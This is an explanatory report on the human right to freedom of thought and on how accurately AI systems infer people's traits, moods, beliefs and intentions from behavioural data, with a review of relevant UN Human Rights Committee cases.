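# Freedom of thought and AI systems that infer mental states

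## What does the right to freedom of thought protect?

Freedom of thought is the human right to think freely on all matters. International treaties group it with freedom of conscience and religion and protect it more strongly than speech or privacy. A state may punish some things people say and may sometimes search their homes, but it may never limit what they think. Courts have seldom applied the right, and no treaty defines the word "thought". For most of the right's history, governments had to ask, threaten or spy to find out what someone thought, but software can now estimate it.

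Suppose an employee has told nobody that she means to resign. Over three weeks she asks the office chatbot about notice periods, updates her CV and stops accepting meetings for the spring. Her employer's AI system combines these traces into a score that rates her 80 per cent likely to leave. Nobody questioned her or used a device on her brain. The system carried out mental-state inference, the technical process of estimating what a person believes, feels, wants or intends. The resulting score is a mental-state attribution, whether or not she really plans to leave. To determine whether it affects her freedom of thought, we can start with the treaties.

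### The treaty texts

The right appears in Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted by the United Nations in 1948. René Cassin, the French delegate, called freedom of thought "the origin of all other rights". Several delegates insisted that it covered political, scientific and philosophical thought as well as religion, and they saw free thinkers, scientists and dissidents as the typical victims of its violation. According to Ahmed Shaheed's *Freedom of thought* (2021), the delegates debated the phrase only briefly and did not explain it. Shaheed, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, an independent expert reporting to the UN, made the first attempt within the UN system to set out the right's full content.

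Unlike the Declaration, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, is a binding treaty. Article 18(1) gives everyone freedom of thought, conscience and religion, including freedom to manifest a religion or belief in worship, observance, practice and teaching. Article 18(2) forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief. The article allows no limits on thought, but Article 18(3) lets states limit the manifestation of a religion or belief, by law and where necessary, to protect public safety, order, health, morals or the rights of others.

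Lawyers call the inner sphere of the mind the forum internum. It is where a person forms and holds thoughts and beliefs, and their outward expression is called the forum externum. Rights in the forum externum are qualified, so a state may limit them by law where this is necessary and proportionate. No emergency or good purpose can justify limiting rights in the forum internum, which are absolute.

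Under Article 4 of the Covenant, a state may suspend, or derogate from, many of its duties when a public emergency threatens the life of the nation. Article 4(2) lists the provisions that a state may not suspend even then, including Article 18 but not Article 17 on privacy or Article 19 on opinion and expression. Suspending a right is different from limiting it. Article 18 also covers public worship, so a state cannot suspend the freedom to worship, but it can limit worship under Article 18(3), for instance to protect health. It can neither suspend nor limit freedom of thought.

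The view that freedom of thought is absolute draws heavily on the work of the UN Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the Covenant. The Committee publishes "general comments" explaining how it understands an article, which carry weight but are not treaty law. *General comment No. 22* (1993) states that Article 18 permits no "limitations whatsoever" on freedom of thought and conscience, and that the freedom covers thoughts "on all matters".

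The Committee also wrote that "no one can be compelled to reveal his thoughts". This is the part of the comment closest to the employee's case, but its strength is unclear. The Committee derived the rule from Article 18(2), which is absolute, and Article 17, which forbids only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy. It did not specify whether the rule itself is absolute or qualified. The rule also concerns compulsion, such as interrogating someone or demanding an oath. The employer's system compelled nothing, and the Committee did not address whether inferring a thought without asking is the same wrong.

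Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights also protects thought, conscience and religion, and allows limits only on their manifestation. The *Guide on Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026), prepared by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights and not binding on its judges, describes the right to hold a belief as absolute and unconditional. A state may not dictate what a person believes or take coercive steps to change it. But the guide deals with deeply held beliefs and refers to a required level of "cogency and importance". A private plan to change jobs would probably not meet that standard, though the Committee's phrase "on all matters" seems to cover it.

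Roberts (2019), a doctoral thesis on Article 9, challenges the dominant view that the provision sets an absolute forum internum above a qualified forum externum. *Think Again* (2025), by the OSCE Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), argues that a right covering only an inner sanctum sounds passive, whereas thinking is an activity that people carry on with others and with the information around them.

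### Four proposed attributes

If the right is absolute, someone has to say what it forbids. Shaheed drew four possible attributes from case law and commentary.

He begins with the freedom not to reveal one's thoughts, which he takes from the Committee's sentence about compulsion. He reads that sentence as implying that mental privacy is a core part of the right. Mental privacy is the interest in preventing others from accessing or inferring one's mental states without permission. It arguably includes a right to stay silent without giving a reason.

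The next attribute is freedom from punishment for one's thoughts, "real or inferred". This covers beliefs, desires, fantasies and intentions that a person never carries out. Punishing someone for a thought may violate the right even if the person never had that thought. Of the four attributes, this one fits the employee best. If her employer cancels a promotion because of the score, it cannot defend this by showing that she had already decided to stay. Shaheed says private bodies may also violate this freedom, but the Covenant binds states. It requires them to "respect and to ensure" the rights it lists, so under the treaty her complaint would be that the state had failed to protect her from her employer.

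The third attribute is protection from impermissible alteration of thought, of which Shaheed reports three categories from the scholarship. Coercion uses force or threats, and can include denying people access to schooling, medical care or work. The Covenant's drafters did not mean the term to cover moral or intellectual persuasion. Modification changes thoughts by acting directly on brain chemistry or function, and may violate the right when the person has not given free and informed consent. Manipulation engages and controls a person's psychology. It is the hardest of the three to distinguish from ordinary influence, and Shaheed suggests weighing factors such as consent and concealment case by case.

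The last element is an enabling environment, which would require the state to foster conditions in which people can think freely, perhaps by giving them access to information. Shaheed says it is uncertain what this duty includes. Some of the people he consulted feared that a government with the power to define ideal conditions for free thought could use it to justify propaganda and re-education.

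These four attributes are proposals, not settled law. A special rapporteur's report does not bind states, and Shaheed wrote that his report did not conclusively resolve what "thought" or "freedom of thought" means. Others who repeat the list tend to omit this caution. ODIHR, for example, states in its introduction that freedom of thought "covers" non-disclosure, freedom from punishment and freedom from impermissible alteration, and calls the four attributes "possible" only a few pages later.

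### What counts as a thought

The drafting records of the Declaration and the Covenant contain nothing on the meaning of "thought". Some commentators believe the drafters left the term vague on purpose, so that the right could develop along with science. Scientists have no agreed definition either. According to Shaheed, neuroscientists generally agree only that thoughts arise when billions of nerve cells fire together.

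One dispute is whether the right protects emotions. The legal scholar Nita Farahany treats a thought as a product of cognition with "rich" or "substantive" content, and holds that emotions, inclinations and preferences fall short of this. Her opponents reply that emotion is part of thinking because it inclines a person to think one thing rather than another. On Farahany's view, the right would not cover many AI outputs, such as mood labels or estimates of what someone would like to buy, because they attribute emotions or preferences. The employee's plan to resign is probably still protected, because it has definite content and Shaheed lists unexecuted intentions among the thoughts that nobody may punish.

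Unconscious processes raise a similar problem. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished fast thinking, which is automatic and largely unconscious, from slow thinking, which takes deliberate effort. If only slow thinking counts as thought, a system that detects a habit or aversion a person has never noticed does not reveal their thoughts. But conscious thinking is also partly automatic, and people often cannot stop a thought once it has started. Some experts therefore define freedom of thought as the ability to develop thoughts without impermissible influence, whether or not the person controls them.

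The third dispute is about where thought happens. Supporters of "extended cognition" argue that a diary, a notebook, a search history or the contents of a phone can be part of a person's thinking and not merely a record of it. They point to people with dementia who use a phone as a substitute for memory and don't intend to share what is on it. Another UN expert, the Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, has suggested that online searches express private "thought". Shaheed is more hesitant. He notes that the right to privacy already gives such material qualified protection, and that absolute protection would cause complications in the justice system. If a search history counted as thought, for example, no judge could order its disclosure, even in a murder inquiry, because the right is absolute.

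The more "thought" includes, the more ordinary state action an absolute right forbids, so anyone who wants to keep the right absolute has a reason to define thought narrowly. The alternative is to make the right less absolute. *Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought* (2025), an article in the *Human Rights Law Review*, proposes a small number of implied limitations on some elements of the right, as long as they leave its essence intact. In *Freedom of thought* (2025), a handbook chapter on brain technology in criminal justice, Ligthart and van de Pol suggest three factors for identifying the cases that deserve absolute protection: the mental effects of an interference and the method behind them, the vulnerability of the victim, and the context. Either approach would make a broad right workable, but once a court may weigh the interests on both sides, freedom of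 thought adds less to what privacy law already offers.

### Opinion, privacy and mental integrity

Freedom of opinion is the right most closely related to freedom of thought. Article 19(1) of the Covenant protects the right to hold opinions without interference, and the drafters regarded "thought" and "opinion" as close in meaning but not identical. A common distinction treats thought as the process and opinion as its result. The difference matters little in practice, since both belong to the forum internum and the UN Human Rights Committee describes both as unconditional.

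The right to privacy covers the home, the family and correspondence as well as the mind, but it is qualified, which means that some interferences can be justified. In a privacy case, a court would ask whether the employer had a lawful basis for the score and whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough. In a freedom of thought case, it would ask only whether there was an interference with thought, because no such interference can be justified. ODIHR asks when mental privacy deserves absolute protection and when qualified protection would be enough, and it treats the question as unsettled in law.

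The right to mental integrity protects the mind against serious interference without consent. It appears in the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights and in Article 5(1) of the *American Convention on Human Rights*, the main human rights treaty of the Organization of American States. Some scholars read it as covering manipulation, though in 2021 Shaheed found that the relevant courts had not yet elaborated on the point. The right applies more readily to harming someone's mind than to learning about it. For example, if a score sits in an employee's personnel file and does not affect her mind, it is hard to describe as an injury to her mental integrity.

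### The American Convention's hybrid right

The American Convention arranges these rights differently from the Covenant. Article 12 protects conscience and religion, while Article 13 grants a single right to "freedom of thought and expression". Article 13(2) prohibits prior censorship but allows later legal liability where necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, health or morals. Shaheed concludes that freedom of thought is "ostensibly not absolute" under this treaty. The Convention binds Chile, which added protection for brain activity to its constitution in 2021.

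The emergency clause supports the same conclusion. Article 27(2) lists the articles that a state may not suspend in war or public danger. The list includes Article 12 and Article 5, which guarantees mental integrity, but not Article 13. Mental integrity could therefore be the safer basis for a claim about the mind during an emergency.

Article 13's clause on censorship and later liability arguably limits only expression, not unspoken thought, because both measures make sense only for something a person has said or published. The text does not settle the point. Chile has also ratified the Covenant, whose Article 18 contains no such clause, so a Chilean claimant need not rely on Article 13.

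| Right | Provision | May a state limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of thought | Covenant, Article 18(1) | No, even in an emergency |
| Manifesting a religion or belief | Covenant, Article 18(3) | Yes, by law and where necessary |
| Holding opinions | Covenant, Article 19(1) | No, according to the UN Human Rights Committee |
| Expression | Covenant, Article 19(2) and (3) | Yes, by law and where necessary |
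| Privacy | Covenant, Article 17 | Yes, if the interference is neither arbitrary nor unlawful |
| Thought and expression together | American Convention, Article 13 | Apparently yes, through later liability |

### UN work since 2021

Shaheed urged the UN human rights system to clarify the right, including through a new general comment. The Human Rights Committee has not produced one, so the 1993 text remains its main statement on freedom of thought. The Committee's current draft, General Comment 38, deals with freedom of association (Humanists International, *Submission on Draft General Comment 38*, 2026), and the previous comment, from 2020, dealt with peaceful assembly.

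Other UN bodies have focused on neurotechnology, devices that measure or alter nervous system activity. The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Impact, opportunities and challenges of neurotechnology* (2024) examined what these devices mean for human rights, including freedom of thought. According to *Guiding principles for states on human rights*, the Council listed freedom of thought among the rights that neurotechnology challenges in April 2025 and asked the Advisory Committee to draft guidelines for applying existing human rights law to these devices.

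Other UN work addresses AI. CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power* (2026) describes a June 2026 report by Irene Khan, the Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, on the power of governments, platforms and AI companies over opinion and expression. In the same month, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights published a study of states' duties across the life of an AI system. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)* page, the study focuses on human rights due diligence. The neurotechnology guidelines will concern neural data, which come from measuring the brain or nervous system, whereas the employer's score came from behavioural data, the records of what people do, write, say or click.

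## How well can AI systems infer what people think, feel and intend?

The employer's score was based on ordinary office records: chat messages, an edited CV and a calendar. AI systems can use such records to draw conclusions about a person's mind, but their accuracy varies widely with what they infer. The records can contain usable evidence of personality traits and openly expressed distress, but evidence of an unspoken plan is usually ambiguous.

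### From behavioural data to an attribution

To infer a person's mental state, an AI system starts with data such as posts, search histories, voice recordings or a phone's location log. It then has to extract signs of what the person thinks, feels or intends.

One method summarises behaviour as numbers called features. For the employee, a feature might be the share of spring meetings she declined, compared with her usual rate. Developers collect features from people whose mental states they already know, usually through questionnaires, and fit a statistical model that links the features to those states. They then apply the model to people who never answered the questionnaire.

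A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, does not need the questionnaire data. The developer gives it the text and an instruction. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) told ChatGPT to rate people's posts on five personality traits from 1 to 5 and to return only the numbers. The prompt in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) adds intermediate steps in which the model summarises the emotional tone, identifies verbal cues and justifies its ratings.

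The output can be a score, a label or a sentence. A prompt in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) instructs an LLM to list everything personal it can infer about a user, with a reason and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each item. The prompt encourages inference from hints and allows "very speculative but plausible" items at a confidence of 0.1 to 0.29. The LLM generates the confidence figure the same way as the rest of its text, so the figure may not match how often such inferences are true. The employee's score of 80 per cent has the same weakness. It is well calibrated if about 80 of every 100 employees who receive it leave, and the employer can find that out only by comparing past scores with actual departures.

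Finally, a person or another program uses the output. A manager might withhold a promotion, or a chatbot might switch to a gentler tone.

### How a chat assistant models its user

A chat assistant can form a model of its user even if no one designed it to. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) points out that users rarely tell a chatbot who they are. But they ask it to write emails and translate text, and these tasks reveal their field of study, their tastes or a belief in astrology. An LLM processes the earlier conversation each time it generates a reply, so any of these cues can affect the answer. The user model may last only as long as the conversation.

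Researchers look for an LLM's momentary model of its user with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the numbers the LLM computes internally while it processes text. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) used probes to predict users' demographic groups when they introduced themselves, and again after one, three and six more rounds of conversation.

High probe accuracy can mislead, however. In 2024, researchers trained probes on the internals of Llama-2-Chat-13B that identified a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared them with a basic classifier that used only the wording of the conversation, without an LLM, and scored 0.92 to 0.98. The probes may therefore have picked up the same verbal cues, so their accuracy cannot establish that the LLM represents its user. It may still do so, but showing this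 would require conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute.

Better evidence comes from checking whether a model's representation of a user changes its answers. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that probes of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, could identify gender-associated features of a user's writing style with an accuracy of 0.988, and that this style changed the model's replies. Probes were much less accurate (0.717) when the gender cue was a male or female name at the end of a message, and the name did not affect the replies. Users can therefore influence an assistant's replies through habits of style they have never noticed.

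Memory features carry information from one conversation to the next. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) audited 7,051 memory entries that ChatGPT had stored and sorted 2,899 of them into types of health disclosure. One of its anonymised examples is a user who drinks four cups of coffee a day and sleeps five hours. A system could use these habits to estimate the user's stress or mood.

Research prototypes organise this material more deliberately. *PGMem* (2026) separates passing states from lasting traits, and counts a statement as a trait only if it would still be true when someone asked the user about themselves "in general". *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) used up to 100 recent ChatGPT conversations from each participant, with at most four user messages per conversation, to infer personality, values, routines, relationships and goals, including intentions.

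Deployed assistants also rely on separate classifiers, programs that assign an account or a message to a category. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes one that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. Its signals include the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. If the classifier estimates that the user is under 18, or is unsure, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and romantic role play. An adult can remove the restrictions by submitting a selfie to an identity-checking service. OpenAI's announcement includes no error rate. A company could use the same signals to build a classifier for mental states, such as boredom or loneliness, rather than age.

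ChatGPT already responds to signs of one mental state, distress. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI began routing some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. More than 170 mental health experts helped the company train ChatGPT to recognise distress, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65 to 80 per cent.

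In May 2026 OpenAI extended this to intentions that become apparent only over several messages or separate chats. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a specially trained model that writes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In more than 4,000 evaluations the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factuality, and in long test conversations about suicide or self-harm, ChatGPT's rate of safe responses improved by 50 per cent. These figures do not measure how often users whom the system treated as dangerous or suicidal really were.

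### What researchers can check an inference against

To measure how accurately an AI system infers a mental state, researchers need an independent record of that state. How good that record can be depends on whether they are studying a trait, a mood, a belief or an intention.

| Target | Example | Usual yardstick | Support for inference from behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | She is conscientious | Personality questionnaire | Well supported for modest differences across many people, weak for one person |
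| Mood or feeling | She has felt low this week | Her own reports | Mixed, and better when she expresses the feeling or the system has her past reports |
| Belief | She thinks her manager dislikes her | Answers that researchers fix in advance, in stories or simulations | Demonstrated in tests, with little direct evidence on real people |
| Specific intention | She plans to resign in June | Her own statement or later conduct | Weak unless she states it |

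Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, similarly distinguish inferring momentary states from ordinary personalisation, which predicts long-term preferences from purchases or browsing. Someone's frustration, or their hesitation before buying something, may be gone a minute later.

Most of these measures depend on self-reports, and people are unreliable even about their own behaviour. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared what participants said about their chatbot use with their actual chat histories. The study's "oracle" roles involve asking a chatbot subjective personal questions, for instance to have it make a decision. When such a role was among a participant's three most frequent uses, the participant left it off their own list or put it near the bottom 49 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for other roles. The researchers could correct those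 reports with the logs, but no such log exists for feelings, so a mismatch between a system's estimate and a self-report does not always mean that the system is wrong.

### Personality traits

Much of the early evidence came from Facebook likes. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a review of computing methods in psychology, describes work by Kosinski and colleagues on more than 58,000 users. Likes predicted political attitudes, among other characteristics, in more than 80 per cent of cases. Results were more modest for the five personality traits that psychologists commonly measure (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Correlations between predicted and self-reported traits ranged from .29 to .43, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

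Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) then compared predictions from likes with people's judgments of the same users and concluded that the computer was more accurate. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, which reused their predictions for 9,327 people, describes the technique as a regression with tenfold cross-validation. Tenfold cross-validation divides the users into ten groups and predicts the personalities in each group with a model fitted on the other nine, so that nobody's own questionnaire feeds into their prediction.

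This method needed thousands of people who had both taken a personality test and shared their data. LLMs removed that requirement. Staab and colleagues (2023) showed that an LLM could infer personal attributes, such as someone's location or income, from innocuous-looking text. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) extended this work to ChatGPT conversations and to Google and YouTube histories. Both studies concern facts about a person's life, which researchers can verify more easily than a state of mind.

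Peters and Matz tested whether LLMs could infer personality from Facebook status updates. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the 200 most recent updates from each of 1,000 adult users, in batches of 20. The users had also completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. The models' scores correlated with the users' own scores at .29 on average, ranging from .22 to .33 across traits. The models achieved much of this accuracy with as few as 20 updates, which averaged 17 words each.

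A correlation of .29 means that the LLM's ratings account for about 8 per cent (.29 squared) of the variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ. Using the ratings to predict personality would make the typical error only about 4 per cent smaller than assuming that everyone is average. If scores follow a bell curve, the ratings would correctly identify the more extraverted of two randomly chosen users about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. An advertiser who reaches a million people can profit from that difference, but an employer deciding about one applicant learns very little from the ratings.

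Other people are not much better. Facebook friends of 68 of the users had rated them on a short questionnaire, and these ratings correlated with the users' self-ratings at about .30. In earlier work, statistical models trained for the task had reached an average of .37. The Facebook posts dated from 2007 to 2012, and the LLMs were 2023 versions. Peters and Matz expected newer text and better prompts to improve the results, so .29 is probably a low estimate for current systems. Even if the correlation doubled, the LLMs' ratings would account for only about a third of the variance in self-ratings.

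### Moods and feelings

According to Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, a 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues found that facial movements sometimes vary with emotion, but did not support treating any particular expression as a reliable and specific sign of one feeling across contexts. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports a more favourable result. When people in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 evocative videos, their facial reactions predicted the average feeling that each video produced "with remarkable accuracy".

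The two findings are compatible, because individual expressions varied widely and averaging cancels much of that variation. Software that watches one employee on a video call cannot average across many people. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, add that researchers have traditionally used posed faces. A system can learn to recognise a posed smile without learning whether a person who smiles is happy.

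The same problem affects speech and text, because most emotion datasets record what observers thought the speaker felt. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on observers' labels and tested them against speakers' own reports. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, an audio model's ratings of how calm or excited people were in natural monologues scored 0.48 against observers' ratings but only 0.03 against the speakers' own. Most models scored around 0.3 against the speakers' own ratings of whether the feeling was negative or positive, and between 0.6 and 0.8 in passages about subjects of great personal importance to the speaker. An LLM judged that importance, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its ratings by hand, so the exact figures are provisional. The pattern is still plausible, because people are more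 likely to show what they feel when they care about the subject.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked people to label the emotions in texts they had written, and found that neither human annotators nor LLMs identified those emotions accurately. Telling the LLMs about the writers' demographic backgrounds helped only slightly.

In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) tested whether more private data improves these inferences. They used about 2.41 million messages from the Instagram archives of 80 adolescents who had a history of depression or suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Ten LLMs tried to predict each participant's answers to eight questionnaires. In the best-performing set-up, the correlation was .38 for how much the adolescents communicated about mental health online, .31 for discrimination and .27 for hostile experiences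 with peers, all of which leave visible evidence in messages.

The correlations for the other five questionnaires, which covered perceived social support, problematic internet use, sleep disturbance, social comparison and belonging, were between −.23 and .06. The LLMs often treated a supportive message as proof that the recipient felt supported. Some predictions looked accurate when measured by their average closeness to the real scores. Those for social comparison were 83 per cent close, yet their correlation with the real scores was −.14. The LLMs had predicted similar, middling scores for nearly everyone, which kept the errors small but did not identify who compared themselves with others more.

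Phone sensors can predict mood better when a system first learns about the individual. *Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* (Balliu, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reports on a study that followed 183 university students with symptoms of depression for up to 40 weeks. The students regularly took a validated depression test, while their phones recorded location, screen use, calls and texts. The researchers computed 1,325 features from these records, fitted their models on the first 70 per cent of each student's test scores and predicted the rest.

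A single model for all students explained less than 5 per cent of the variance in later depression scores. Adjusting that model for each student's usual level of depression raised the figure to between 30 and 46 per cent. A separate model for each student explained 37 to 66 per cent. The single model failed partly because the same behaviour was linked to different symptoms in different students. For example, moving between more varied places went with worse depression in one student and milder depression in another.

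The highest figures need some caution. Students took the test about every ten days, so the researchers estimated the scores for the days in between. They obtained 66 per cent by drawing a smooth curve through the scores, but 37 per cent by carrying the last score forward. The personal models also required a student's past test results, so an employer or app with only phone data would have to rely on the general model. Long studies of this kind are rare. *Links between self-monitoring data collected through smartphones and smartwatches* cites a systematic review that found only nine studies that tracked patients with depressive disorders for 12 weeks or more. Six of them showed some ability to predict depressive episodes.

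### Beliefs

Inferring a belief is harder because behaviour depends on both beliefs and desires. Someone who stops going to a favourite café may believe it has closed, or may no longer like the coffee. Researchers in machine theory of mind build software to distinguish between such explanations by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the people or agents it observes.

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, tested software that infers mental states from movement in a simulated town with 24 destinations. Each simulated pedestrian had fixed preferences and could wrongly believe that some places were closed. From only the pedestrians' current and past paths, the software estimated what each one wanted, which places it believed were open and where it was heading. The main clue to a false belief was a change in habits. If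 a pedestrian had recently stopped visiting a place it had often visited, the software could infer that the pedestrian believed the place was closed. The software predicted destinations better than models that ignored mental states. When the researchers changed an inferred belief about a destination from open to closed, the predicted chance of a visit fell.

Doering and colleagues used a simulation because real behavioural records don't show what people believed. They explain that without this information, nobody can tell whether a system is inferring a belief or has only learned a pattern that happens to accompany it. The software also worked from a fixed list of possible beliefs and assumed that pedestrians took roughly the shortest route, whereas real people may believe almost anything and often take detours.

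Researchers test LLMs differently, by asking them questions about characters in stories. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark, SimpleToM, on which leading models correctly inferred characters' mental states more than 95 per cent of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour less than half the time. For example, a model might correctly state that a shopper does not know the milk is sour, then predict that she will put it back. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes another 2024 test, whose designers used an automated search to find difficult stories. The leading models of the time scored only slightly above chance on it, although training on similar stories improved accuracy by about 27 percentage points. These scores come from older models and do not establish a fixed limit.

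Higher scores on such tests would not be enough to show that AI systems can infer what people think in real life, since a test story contains all the evidence needed for the answer. Wang and colleagues report growing criticism of these tests for using static, artificial scenes about third parties. In a real conversation, a person's aims emerge slowly and change. *TurnFlow* (2026) tested nine recent LLMs, including Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 490 scenarios in which a simulated user revealed requirements over many turns. The models could give helpful replies along the way and still fail to reconcile all the user's requirements in the final decision. This is a failure to track stated aims, which should be easier than inferring hidden ones.

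### Intentions and rare events

Some intentions are easy to detect because people announce them. If an employee tells a chatbot that she is resigning in June, the system only has to recognise what she said. Otherwise, it has to infer her plans from clues that also fit many people who aren't planning to resign. Workers may update their CVs because they fear redundancy, or ask about notice periods on behalf of a friend.

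Even a good detector performs poorly when the intention is rare. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 employees, or 1 per cent, intend to leak confidential documents. The company buys a detector with 90 per cent sensitivity, meaning it flags 90 of every 100 people who have the intention. It also has 90 per cent specificity, meaning it clears 90 of every 100 people who do not.

The detector flags 90 of the 100 would-be leakers. It also flags 10 per cent of the other 9,900 employees, which is 990 people. Of the 1,080 alarms, 90 are correct:

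90 ÷ (90 + 990) ≈ 0.083

A salesperson could truthfully call the detector 90 per cent accurate, but only about 8 per cent of the employees it flags intend to leak anything. It is much better at clearing people, since only 10 of the 8,920 employees it does not flag intend to leak anything.

The result depends heavily on how common the intention is (the base rate). If 20 per cent of employees planned to resign, about 69 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If only 1 per cent planned to resign, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.1 per cent for even half its alarms to be correct.

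Chatbot companies deal with much rarer states. The technology newsletter Platformer reported OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users, or about 1.2 million people, express suicidal intent in a given week. At that base rate, a detector with 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity would be right in about 1.3 per cent of its alarms. OpenAI's own systems may be far more specific than this, and many of these users state their intent openly, which makes it easier to detect.

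Adjusting a detector's threshold trades one kind of error for another. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of content they should have blocked, and that the company was tuning the thresholds. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but produces more false alarms. That may be a good trade when the person flagged is given a helpline number, but it is a bad one when they are dismissed from a job, because most of the people dismissed would have intended no harm.

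### Comparison with brain signals

Inferences from brain measurements have the same problems. Horiuchi draws on Poldrack's point about brain imaging that activity in one region does not prove that a particular mental process is under way. The strength of the inference depends on how selectively the region responds to that process and how likely the process was in the first place, so base rates matter here as they do for inferences from chat logs.

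Brain decoding also depends on the individual. Han and Chen, whose analysis Horiuchi also summarises, argue that what a brain-computer interface can decode depends partly on the task, the calibration for each user and whether the user cooperates or resists. Similarly, the phone study's models worked well only after learning from each student's earlier test results. Both methods produce estimates, which can be wrong.

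In practice, neural measurement and behavioural inference differ in how the data are collected. Neural measurement requires a device, which may be invasive, and some devices can immediately stimulate the brain in response to a signal. Behavioural inference can use records people have already left, without their cooperation and long after the event. Peters and Matz had ChatGPT rate people's personalities from Facebook posts written more than a decade earlier.

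## What have courts decided about freedom of thought?

Courts have rarely decided a case on freedom of thought, although more than 100 national constitutions recognise it. In 2021 Shaheed found that the UN Human Rights Committee had applied the right once at most, and that the European Court of Human Rights had avoided ruling on it. Several people who invoked the right won their cases on other grounds, such as expression, association or physical liberty. The leading judgments concern prisons, psychiatric wards, identity cards and lie detectors, not software that estimates a person's plans from office records.

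### The UN Human Rights Committee

People can complain to the Committee about a state that has accepted the Covenant's Optional Protocol. The Committee then issues "views" on whether the state broke the Covenant. These views carry authority, but no court enforces them.

Shaheed's one possible exception is the UN Human Rights Committee's *Yong-Joo Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003). In the 1980s Kang handed out pamphlets criticising South Korea's military government. In 1985 security agents held him incommunicado for 36 days and, by his account, tortured him until he confessed to spying for North Korea. A court sentenced him to life imprisonment. Prison officials classified him as a communist, a label he rejected, and put him under an "ideology conversion system". The system offered prisoners better treatment and a better chance of parole if they renounced their political views. Kang refused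 and spent 13 years in solitary confinement.

The Committee found the system coercive. It held that South Korea had breached Article 18(1), which protects thought, conscience and religion, and Article 19(1), which protects opinion, both in conjunction with Article 26's ban on discrimination. Offering benefits can therefore violate these rights, at least when a state offers them to a prisoner to change his political opinion.

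However, the Committee's reasoning does not fit an absolute right. It described the system as a restriction on expression and on the manifestation of belief, and wrote that South Korea had "failed to justify" it as necessary for any of the purposes for which Articles 18 and 19 allow limits. If it had treated forced conversion as an interference with thought itself, it would have had no reason to ask whether the system was necessary.

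The solitary confinement fell under Article 10, which requires states to treat prisoners humanely. According to the Committee, South Korea had apparently confined Kang for so long solely because of his "presumed political opinion". Officials had attributed a belief to him and punished him for it, although he denied holding it. This closely resembles what Shaheed means by punishment for inferred thoughts, but the Committee decided the point without mentioning freedom of thought and again asked whether the state had a good enough justification.

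In two other South Korean cases, the UN Human Rights Committee left Article 18 undecided. *Communication No. 628/1995* (1998) concerned Tae-Hoon Park, who had joined a group of young Koreans while studying in Chicago and marched in peaceful demonstrations there. A South Korean court gave him a suspended sentence for siding with North Korea. In its reply to the Committee, the government listed among the facts of his crime that he "sympathized with the view" that the United States controlled South Korea through its military dictatorship. Although that reads like punishment for a thought, Park had also expressed his views, and the Committee decided the case on freedom of expression. It found that South Korea had not specified what threat he posed, and concluded that it did not need to address Article 18.

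The UN Human Rights Committee's *Communication No. 1119/2002* (2005) involved Jeong-Eun Lee, a student representative who went to prison for belonging to a national student federation. South Korea's Supreme Court had declared the federation an "enemy-benefiting group". Lee argued that the courts had convicted him for the federation's ideology rather than its actions. Shaheed lists this as another case about expression, but the Committee decided it on freedom of association. It held that a state must show both that such a prosecution averts a real rather than hypothetical danger and that milder measures would not be enough.

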